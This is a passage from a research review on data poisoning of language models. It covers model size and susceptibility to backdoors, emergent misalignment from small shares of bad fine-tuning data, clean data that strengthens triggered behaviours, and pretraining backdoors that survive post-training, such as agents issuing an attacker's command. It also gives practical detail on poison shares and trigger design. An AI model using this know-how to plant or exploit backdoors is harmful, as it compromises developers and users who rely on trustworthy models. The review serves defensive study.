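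The learning rate is another possible cause. It was the same for all 24 models, and a step of a given size may change a large model's answers more than a small one's. In the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples needed depended heavily on the learning rate.

### Gemma 2 and the weight of the recipe

Contrary to the overall trend, larger Gemma 2 models learned less than smaller ones from the harmful demonstrations and much less from the politically biased answers. The backdoor showed no clear trend. Bowen and colleagues singled out this family after seeing the results, so its unusual slope could partly be luck. To correct for that, they used a Bayesian estimate that pulls each family's slope towards the average. Even with this correction, the slope for political bias after five epochs was −0.141, more than three times as steep as the overall trend and in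 the opposite direction. The estimated probability that larger Gemma 2 models learn less of this bias was at least 99.7% at every epoch.

The researchers offer two explanations. One is distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another model's outputs. The other is that the small Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable and the large ones are typical, since the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. If that is right, the Gemma 2 results are not evidence about how to protect large models. Distinguishing between the explanations would require comparing models of the same size trained with and without distillation.

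Without Gemma 2, the size trend is significant for all three training sets at every epoch, except for the backdoor set after the first epoch. But the estimates that include Gemma 2 are a better guide to an untested model family, because its developer's training recipe might resemble Google's. Those estimates also allow for a new family in which larger models pick up harmful examples at the same rate as smaller ones, or more slowly.

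### Earlier and later comparisons

The idea that larger models are easier to poison during fine-tuning goes back at least to Wan, Wallace and colleagues' *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on ten sets of texts labelled for sentiment or toxicity, adding 100 mislabelled examples that contained a chosen phrase. They tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, using negative texts that contained the phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model wrongly labelled these texts positive more than twice as often as the smallest model. The largest model showed no further increase, but the 3-billion-parameter model was already wrong nearly every time.

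Larger models also reached a given error rate in fewer training steps. However, the test tasks were new to the models, so this may be because larger models generalized more readily from the poisoned examples, not because they learned or remembered them better.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the models fail at any task when the phrase appeared. This time the largest model was the most robust. Its scores fell by 25.0 points on average, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. So in this first large comparison, the direction of the trend depended on which behaviour the attacker wanted.

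In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the data for preference training instead. They tested 22 models with two attacks, each using a trigger. One attack poisoned 3% of the data to make the model mention a chosen brand or political topic. The other poisoned 5% to make the model's answers worse in some respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers describe the effect of size as mixed. The table gives their average attack scores for the smallest and largest model in each family that they tested at several sizes.

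| Family | Sizes | Inserted mentions | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B to 32B | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4B to 14B | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B to 9B | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6B to 9B | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7B to 13B | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

"Mixed" is accurate for the inserted mentions, where the effect grows with model size in three families and shrinks in three. But the attack that degrades answers has a greater effect on larger models in all six families. Part of that increase may come from the measure, which is the drop in quality relative to a clean model. If larger models write better answers to begin with, their quality can drop more. Gemma 2 shows the same increase as the other families, so whatever reversed its trend in Bowen and colleagues' experiments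 does not protect its larger models against poisoning in general.

Differences between training recipes can far outweigh differences in size. Among models with 6 to 9 billion parameters, the score for inserted mentions ranged from 0.7 for Yi 1.5 to 66.9 for Llama 2. The choice of trigger mattered as much. For one target brand, the same Llama 3 model scored from about 5 to about 97 depending on the trigger.

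More recent work has not settled the matter. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the model to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year when doing one kind of writing task. Across 864 combinations of model and attack, model size had a partial correlation of 0.05 with attack success, which was not statistically significant. The required length of the text and the choice of task mattered far more.

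That analysis pools all the families, so differences between recipes could hide a trend within each one. The average success rates for poem writing suggest that they do. In Qwen 2, the rates are 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2% and 47.6% from the smallest model to the largest, and in Qwen 3 they rise from 33.7% to 46.5%. Gemma 2 is again the exception, with 38.4% at 2 billion parameters and 35.8% at 9 billion, though a gap that small may be noise.

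Two other recent comparisons measure only how successful an attack can become. One of them, *MetaBackdoor* (2026), reports success rates near 100% for one backdoor in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. With all the rates so close to the maximum, they don't reveal any difference in how fast the models learned the backdoor.

Hossain and colleagues searched separately for each model's most damaging training settings, while limiting how much general ability it could lose. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen 3 reached a harm score of 0.81 at 8 billion parameters and 0.86 at 32 billion. Llama 3 reached 0.83 at 8 billion and 0.93 at 70 billion. Under a stronger attack, the smaller and larger Qwen models scored 0.89 and 0.88. With settings chosen for each model, the smaller models therefore scored at most 0.10 below the larger ones. These results bear on how easily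 fine-tuning removes safety training. They don't test how harmful examples compete with clean data, because the harmful examples were not a rare part of a larger dataset.

### Clean examples can help the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can in some cases strengthen a rare lesson, whereas a simple interference account says it can only erode one. They told a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained that name, and never otherwise.

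Longer training does not explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists supply a contrast. If every example has both the number task and the name, the data do not show which of them goes with the hidden trait, and the model tends to associate the trait with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the name leads the model to associate the trait with the name instead. Unrelated instruction data did not have this effect.

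The finding complicates comparisons between training sets. In Bowen and colleagues' backdoor data, the clean examples were coding tasks that closely resembled the poisoned ones but differed in the year. Their harmful demonstrations were mixed with book extracts that resembled them very little. If the effect of model size differs between the two datasets, the cause could be how well models of different sizes exploit the contrast between harmful and harmless examples, rather than how well they resist being overwritten.

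### Fast learning and long memory

Most of this evidence suggests that larger models of the same family often take up more bad behaviour from the same examples. Whether they keep it longer is a separate matter, as a small invented model shows. Let $s$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of a bad habit. Each encounter with poison closes a fraction $g$ of the remaining distance to 1, and the clean training before the next encounter multiplies the result by a retention factor $r$:

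$$s \leftarrow r\,\bigl[s + g(1-s)\bigr]$$

Suppose each poisoned example closes a fraction $g$ of the gap between a habit's current strength and its maximum of 1, and a fraction $r$ of that strength survives each stretch of clean training. Let a large network have $g = 0.3$ and $r = 0.8$, and a small one $g = 0.1$ and $r = 0.95$. Right after the fifth poisoned example, the habit's strength is 0.64 in the large network and 0.37 in the small one, so someone who measured only then would conclude that the large one is more vulnerable. After ten more stretches of clean training, the strength is 0.07 in the large network and 0.22 in the small one. Real networks might not differ in this way, but measurements of uptake alone cannot rule it out. In the pretraining runs of Graf and colleagues, models of different sizes took up a brand preference about equally, but at the highest poison share the larger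 ones kept less of it after clean fine-tuning.

Bowen and colleagues' models had little time to forget one poisoned example before training on another. With four examples per step, a poisoned example came up about every 12 steps when 2% of the data was poisoned, and about every 50 when 0.5% was. Each epoch also repeated the same examples.

The regression slopes for harmful demonstrations and political bias did not shrink during training, as they should have if sample efficiency were the whole explanation and the smaller models were catching up. But the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the five epochs. The first two epochs accounted for about 64% of the summed step sizes and the last for only 4%, so the smaller models had little opportunity to catch up late in training.

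Comparing poison shares indirectly tests whether larger models are less affected by interference, because a lower share means longer gaps between bad examples. If they are, their lead should widen as the share falls. In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues found this pattern for political bias from the third epoch onwards. After the first epoch, however, the effect was reversed for both political bias and harmful demonstrations, and they found no effect in either direction for the backdoor. The later political bias result may instead reflect small models catching up at high shares because the large ones are near the maximum score.

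The fine-tuning method also makes it harder to connect these results to width. Bowen and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small add-on matrices. They set the rank of these matrices to 16, so the change to any layer could use at most 16 independent directions, whatever the model's size. A wider layer has more directions to choose from, but the number fine-tuning could use at once did not grow with width as it does in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

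It is also unclear whether results from LoRA carry over to full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, attack success averaged 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They attribute the gap to the poison's signal being diluted across many more parameters, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain some of the gap.

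### What would show reduced interference

The retention test suited to rare tasks in pretraining would also work here. Researchers would teach models of several sizes the bad behaviour equally well, then measure it after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps on clean data alone. A second set of runs would vary the gaps between poisoned examples without putting more of them in each update. If reduced interference explains the advantage of larger models, that advantage should grow as the gaps get longer.

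Gradient measurements could show whether clean training causes the forgetting. Researchers could apply the interference formula, $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$, with clean data as batch A and the poisoned examples as batch B, replacing $-\eta\, g_A$ with the optimiser's actual update. They could then add up the resulting changes in loss over a gap to predict how much the model forgets, and compare that prediction with the forgetting they measure. Unlike the cosines that Huang and colleagues measured in OLMo, this calculation accounts for the size of each update.

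The models also need to be compared at equal loss on clean data, because a larger model may learn every fine-tuning example sooner, harmful or not. If the larger model no longer shows more harmful behaviour when both models predict held-out clean examples equally well, general learning speed is enough to explain its earlier lead. Wan and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy and the poison's success rate during training for their 3-billion-parameter model. After two epochs, its accuracy was only 4.5% below the level it had after ten, but the poison worked 21.4% of the time, compared with 92.8% after ten. Plotting the same two curves for several model sizes would show whether larger models learn the poison at a lower level of ordinary accuracy than smaller models do, or go through the same sequence faster.

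## Rare harmful examples that carry no trigger

A harmful example without a trigger conflicts with the refusals in the safety fine-tuning data. The damage from a few such examples depends on whether anything in their prompts distinguishes them from the refusals.

### Conflicting answers to the same request

When a model cannot tell prompts apart, its loss is lowest if it answers harmfully as often as the training data does, whatever its size. To see why, let $p$ be the fraction of harmful answers in the data and $q$ the probability that the model gives one. Its average loss on the choice between the two kinds of answer is

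$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero when $q = p$. If 10 of 10,000 training answers are harmful, the model with the lowest loss answers harmfully 0.1% of the time.

Training pushes only weakly towards that exact rate of 0.1%. A model that answered harmfully 0.01% of the time would have an average loss only 0.0014 nats higher (nats are the units of loss computed with natural logarithms). The 0.1% figure also assumes that the developer samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. Many developers lower the temperature, which makes likely continuations even more likely. If the choice between refusing and complying depends on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, cutting 1,000 harmful answers in a million to about one.

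### When a model can tell contexts apart

Real prompts differ. Suppose all 10 harmful answers concern one obscure subject, which comes up in 50 of the 10,000 prompts. A model that cannot recognise the subject answers harmfully 0.1% of the time on everything, while one that can recognise it answers harmfully 20% of the time on that subject and almost never elsewhere. If users ask about the same mixture of subjects, both models give about 1,000 harmful answers per million conversations, but the second gives nearly all of them in the 5,000 conversations about that subject, so a tester who never raises it would probably find nothing wrong.

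Model size could affect whether a model learns to recognise the subject, which lowers the average loss by about 0.0054 nats per prompt. This reduction corresponds roughly to a feature's utility in the toy theory of Huang and colleagues. Wider networks have room for features of lower utility, so they are more likely to learn this one. By this reasoning, a larger model would concentrate its harmful answers in contexts that resemble the bad examples, without giving more harmful answers overall.

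In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) observed such a concentration, though they did not compare model sizes. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and versions of the same questions set at sea. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but it gave them 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% of the time on three of the maritime versions.

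### How much bad data broad misbehaviour takes

The argument about conflicting answers doesn't predict that result, because the maritime questions did not ask for recipes. The model misbehaved on prompts unlike any it had seen answered harmfully. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is why rare misaligned examples are worrying. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with no clean examples mixed in. The measured rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

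In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how much bad data it takes to make GPT-4o misaligned. They trained it on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the share that were incorrect. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75% and was still mild.

They also looked inside the model for patterns of activity that had grown stronger. One pattern normally responds to toxic speech by disreputable characters. Amplifying it could make an aligned model misbehave, and the same pattern could be used to suppress misbehaviour in a misaligned model. They suggest that the model learned such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens them because they make those answers more likely. If so, the bad examples only need to strengthen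 a feature the model already has, whereas a rare task in the toy theory needs capacity for a new one.

This pattern was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, even though measured misalignment was still zero. The apparent threshold in behaviour may therefore be the point at which a gradual internal change first shows up in answers.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found effects at much lower doses by testing whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. They added wrong medical advice to an ordinary instruction dataset. At a ratio of 1%, the honesty score fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the original models. They report that deception rises clearly at 2% bad data in Qwen, but only at about 30% in Llama. The Llama threshold is shaky because the model's deception rate was 30.6% at a ratio of 30% but 26.7%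 at 50%, about where the untouched model started. The published percentages correspond to roughly 180 test cases, so differences of four or five points could be chance.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, report noticeable moral misalignment in GPT-4o only when more than 75% of its finance, health or legal training data was wrong. They contradict themselves about smaller proportions, reporting in one passage that 10–25% bad data had no significant effect and in another that it increased dangerous answers tenfold, so only their result for high proportions is much use.

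| Study | Bad data | Clean data | Test | Share of bad data at which misbehaviour appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong health advice | Correct health advice | General questions | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | General questions | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong finance, health or legal advice | Correct advice | General questions | Above 75% |
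| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | General questions | At most 2.1% misaligned, even at 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code | Helpful conversations | Same questions, code-like format | 5% or less |
| Hu and colleagues (2025) | Wrong medical advice | General instructions | Honesty under pressure | 1% |

These results don't point to a single threshold. The two rows from Dubiński and colleagues describe the same models, so the difference comes entirely from the test. Their clean data was ordinary conversations, which resemble the general questions, and making it just a tenth of the training set kept answers to those questions almost free of misalignment. When a system prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% bad data and only 25.0% with 90%. On some questions, misalignment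 peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then fell. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that the share had little effect on dishonesty, with only marginal improvements when it was reduced from 50%.

The content of the examples matters too. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, sorting training data into benign and malign misses key aspects of emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected how readily models became misaligned and how readily they recovered. This makes percentages from different datasets hard to compare.

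Even the lowest dose in the table is high for pretraining. A share of 1% is about 6,000 times the share of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. None of these experiments tests whether a few hundred bad documents scattered through a web corpus could shift a model's general behaviour.

### Does the effect grow with model size?

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the widest range of model sizes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 coding examples, training one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. An automated judge used a scale of 0 to 10 to score each copy's completions of 240 neutral sentence openings. The researchers measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the two copies' scores.

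The gap grew with model size (correlation 0.67). Only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant gap in both training runs. Three others showed one in a single run, and seven showed none in either. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect requires a minimum model capacity and becomes consistent above 200 billion parameters.

That threshold is based on very few models. The correlation comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, two of which are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The largest open models also use only part of their network for each token, about 37 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 22 billion in Qwen3-235B. By that measure, the largest model would be Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the effect in only one of two runs.

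The threshold also disappears with different data. When the same researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, including the small ones, although the effect still grew with size (a correlation of 0.90). Some of this misalignment is close to the training task, since the test includes questions about safety and harm. Models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters can generalise badly. Turner and colleagues, whose results Wang and colleagues summarise, studied models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and reached 40% misalignment in a model of 14 billion.

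Results within smaller ranges of model size are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found about 42% misalignment in Qwen3-32B after medical fine-tuning and at most 9% in the 8-billion-parameter version. They also cite Dickson, who found less misalignment in larger models across a range of 1 to 32 billion parameters, though that trend was not statistically significant.

The newest comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), found no clear relationship between model size and misbehaviour. It covered eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 13 bad datasets and tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, excluding test questions on the subject of the training data. Each model's score is the increase in its misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible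 outcome.

| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27B | 0.001 |

The comparisons within families are the most informative. The larger Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smaller one, and the two Gemma 3 models tied. The highest and lowest scores are harder to interpret. Ministral also lost general ability, which may have inflated its score, and the fine-tuning method may have missed most of the layers that pass information between tokens in Qwen3.8. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much scores vary between training runs. Their largest models were also much smaller than those in which Schreiber and Goldstein found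 a consistent effect from insecure code, so both studies could be right.

Where size does have an effect, faster learning may explain it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had almost finished learning to write insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. A larger model that learns the task sooner would spend more of a run of fixed length in the later stage, where misalignment develops. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), and no strong run stayed better aligned while fitting the bad data equally well. Comparing model sizes at equal loss on the bad data would show whether size has any effect beyond faster learning.

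Misalignment can also increase more in larger models when the training data contains no harmful examples. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models were repeatedly trained to imitate how they themselves behaved when the prompt contained an extra, harmless cue. The increase in misalignment grew steadily with model size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The proposed reason is that larger models respond more strongly to cues in the prompt, which doesn't involve remembering rare data. The smallest models were also more compliant with harmful requests before this training, so they had less room to get worse.

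None of these studies varied the share of bad examples and the model size together. The experiments that mixed bad examples with benign ones each covered only a few models, and the comparisons across model sizes used only bad examples. So it is still unknown whether a smaller share of bad examples is enough to affect larger models.

### Clean examples that make the poison work

Clean data, which most of these mixing experiments use as a remedy, made the poisoning more effective in the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues. Adding 100,000 clean number lists to 5,000 poisoned ones raised the rate of German answers to the trigger name from 0% to 72%. None of the lists contained any German. The behaviour passed between models by subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait by training on unrelated output from another model with that trait. This normally requires the two models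 to start as copies of the same network.

Poisoned lists had little effect without clean ones. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German at most 4% of the time. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, the rate rose from 0% with no poison to a peak of 58.7% with 30% poison, then fell to 0% with only poison. A second set of runs had a lower peak at a slightly different share, so the exact maximum is uncertain. The effect also required a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German 18% of the time, and 1,500 produced it 70% of the time.

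The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, training a model on 600 examples that used obsolete 19th-century bird names rarely changed how it answered other questions. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with bird names still in use, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to prompts with the trigger, up from 8.1%. Their automated judge was lenient, so the true rate is probably lower. Adding clean images had a similar effect on a small image classifier, raising its error rate from 9.8% to 60.5% on marked images of digits that were never poisoned in training.

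The experiment closest to real safety practice involved misalignment. Developers sometimes train a model with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it. Clarke and colleagues attached such a prompt to examples of a model gaming its scoring criteria. The clean examples were honest answers to similar tasks, given under an ordinary instruction. Every training set had 970 examples, so each added clean example replaced a poisoned one.

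When all 970 examples were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were poisoned and the number of training steps was the same, the rate was 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%. The choice of clean data also affected the results, with general instructions giving 9.7% and mathematics problems 6.0%. The researchers reported each run at its worst point in training, which raised the rates a little.

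All these examples had a feature that marked the poison. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the German experiment, the effect vanished in all nine versions they tried. They also tested bad examples with no marker. Training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made 19–25% of Qwen3-8B's answers misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instruction examples reduced that to 3.4–6.4%, close to the original model's 4.8%. But when the same bad examples carried an inoculation prompt, dilution failed under that prompt. Even with the added clean data, 49–54% of the model's answers were misaligned with the prompt, compared with only 3.3–5.4% without it. These ranges come from pairs of runs, but the contrast is large.

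An attacker doesn't have to plant that distinguishing feature. In the recipe experiment it was fish. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it could also be a subject area, for instance when a developer trains a model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has a hidden flaw.

### A regression model of the contrast

Their explanation uses ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. The model can attribute the trait to the task (continuing number lists) or to the trigger (the name). Let $b_1$ be the amount it attributes to the task and $b_2$ the amount it attributes to the trigger, and set the full trait to 1. There are $n_p$ poisoned examples, which contain both features, and $n_c$ clean ones, which contain only the task and show no trait. The fit minimises

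$$n_p(1-b_1-b_2)^2 + q\,n_c\,b_1^2 + a\,b_1^2 + c\,b_2^2$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while $a$ and $c$ are the penalties on the two attributions. The penalty $c$ is much larger than $a$ because a network represents a whole task more strongly than a single name, and so needs only a small adjustment to attach the trait to the task. Solving for the trigger gives

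$$b_2 = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

The values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ are illustrative. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $b_2 = 1/(1+0.3+30) \approx 0.03$, and the model links almost all of the trait to the task. An ordinary conversation contains no number lists, so the trait doesn't appear there even if the user gives the name. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$) penalizes linking the trait to the task. The last term in the denominator drops from 30 to 0.015, and $b_2$ rises to about 0.76. With unrelated clean data ($q = 0$), $b_2$ stays at 0.03.

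The formula also explains why teaching the trait takes a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, $c/n_p$ is 30, so no amount of clean data can raise $b_2$ above about 0.03. But the formula wrongly implies that poisoned examples alone can never teach the trait. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained with no clean data began to answer in German after about 50,000 poisoned lists, and did so every time after 200,000 lists.

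Dilution alone cannot explain these results, but it still has an effect. In two runs with 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates of German were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they were 0% and 2%, and only about one batch in three contained a poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the researchers saw no such decline, even with 400,000 clean ones. Clean data can therefore help a model identify what distinguishes the poisoned examples, but it can also space them too far apart for their effect to accumulate. Reduced interference in larger models would ease only the spacing problem.

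Clarke and colleagues did not test the effect of scale. Their two language models have 4 and 8 billion parameters, but they come from different families and needed different training settings. The regression suggests that size could matter through the penalty $c$, which is inversely proportional to the square of how strongly the network represents the distinguishing feature. With unlimited clean data, the trigger receives half of the trait when $n_p = c$, which is 1,500 examples in the illustration. If a larger model represented the feature twice as strongly, 375 examples would be enough for the trigger to receive half.

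## Whether pretraining backdoors survive clean post-training

Developers write or select most of their post-training data themselves, so it is much more likely to be clean than web text. A backdoor that enters through the web must survive thousands of clean updates and then work in a chat format that did not appear in the poisoned documents. Two teams have trained models of several sizes from poisoned pretraining through to a finished assistant.

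### Four behaviours in models of up to 7 billion parameters

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained OLMo-type models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then put every model through clean supervised fine-tuning and clean preference training, both of which included safety data.

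The researchers planted four behaviours in separate sets of models. Three depended on a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which could expose private instructions), and complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's answers to comparison questions in favour of one of two competing products or a false statement of fact.

The gibberish backdoor was the most successful. After post-training, it worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models behaved like clean ones. The prompt-repeating backdoor and the biased comparisons also survived.

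The harmful-compliance backdoor had no measurable effect on safety, but post-training was not the reason. Even before any safety training, the poisoned models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request, and the trigger mostly made them ramble. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour takes more examples to learn than the others. So it tells us nothing about persistence, because the models had not learned the behaviour in the first place. (Backdoors that researchers add later, by fine-tuning on large amounts of bad data, are a different case.)

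Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if poisoned models still differ measurably from clean ones after post-training. This standard is easy to meet and does not show how much of the original effect survived. The original effect was hard to measure because the attacks targeted conversations, which models are not trained to hold until post-training. Zhang and colleagues published only sample outputs from the pretrained models.

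They also tried the gibberish backdoor at lower poison shares. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived at 0.001%, or a million tokens. The lowest share, 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, had no clear effect, so the threshold lies between 100,000 and a million poisoned tokens. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, which had no post-training, about 170,000 tokens of gibberish poison were too few and 420,000 were enough. The two ranges overlap, so there is no sign that an attacker needs much more poison for this simple behaviour to survive post-training. The comparison is rough, because the documents and tests differed.

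Only the prompt-repeating backdoor showed a trend with size. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a hand-written request meant to make a clean model reveal its prompt. The backdoor extracted less than this request did from the 604-million-parameter model but more from the larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

The other behaviours showed no pattern that size clearly explained, but this is weak evidence against a size effect. The gibberish backdoor was already close to its maximum. The models were also trained on only 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run, so they differed less in ability than in size. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 47% for the smallest model to 51% for the largest, whereas a fully trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo scores 63%. If size matters because larger models are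 more capable, this experiment was unlikely to detect the effect.

### An agent backdoor at three sizes

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether larger models keep a backdoor after post-training. They pretrained three model sizes on the same data, 0.1% of it poisoned, with the same training settings. They trained each poisoned configuration three times with different random seeds.

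The post-training used only clean data and turned the models into agents that do tasks on a computer by issuing commands. Supervised fine-tuning was by far the longest stage, at roughly 11,000 steps, or five passes through about 144,000 examples. Preference training took only about 220 steps, on about 9,400 pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then used 200 practice tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger for the attacker's command. One was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, and the other was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

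They used about 1,000 test prompts. Success over 32 attempts again means that the command appeared in at least one of 32 responses to a prompt. The single-attempt rate is the percentage of all responses that contained it. The table gives both measures after the last stage of training, for poison that states the backdoor's rule in prose. Brackets show the lowest and highest of the three runs.

| Trigger | Model | Success over 32 attempts | Single-attempt rate |
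|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The gap between the largest and smallest models depends heavily on how success is measured. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's success rate is about 7 times the smallest model's over 32 attempts and about 70 times as high on single attempts. The 32-attempt rule understates the gap because it raises low rates much more than high ones.

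The two columns also show that the backdoor worked unevenly across prompts. If every response had a 10.9% chance of containing the command, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 97% of prompts, but the figure for the 1.7-billion-parameter models was 51.9%. Some of that gap comes from averaging three very different runs, but the highest run has the same kind of gap, so the backdoor must have worked often on some prompts and hardly ever on others.

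There were only three runs per size, and their results varied widely. The trend is still fairly convincing for the ordinary-text trigger, because all three runs of the largest model scored higher than all six runs of the smaller ones. If size made no difference, that would happen about once in 84 times. For the rare string, the ranges overlap, and the lowest-scoring 4-billion-parameter run (3.8%) scored below the highest-scoring 1.7-billion-parameter run (9.4%).

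The poison almost certainly caused the behaviour. Models with clean pretraining never issued the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of responses to the rare-string tasks when the trigger was absent. The ordinary-text trigger worked about as well on variants that had never appeared in the poison as on those that had (92.0% against 92.2% for the largest models after supervised fine-tuning), so those models had learned a general pattern.

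The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret. The ordinary text appeared in requests where a command like the attacker's was a fairly natural answer, while the rare string was attached to unrelated tasks. This difference in tasks may explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

Hu and colleagues wrote some poisoned documents as example conversations demonstrating the behaviour, and others as ordinary prose stating as fact that the trigger calls for the action. At 4 billion parameters, the prose version of the ordinary-text backdoor reached 92.7% over 32 attempts, compared with 3.2% for the demonstrations. On single attempts, the figures were 50.9% and 0.1%. For the rare string, the demonstrations ended at 0.0%.

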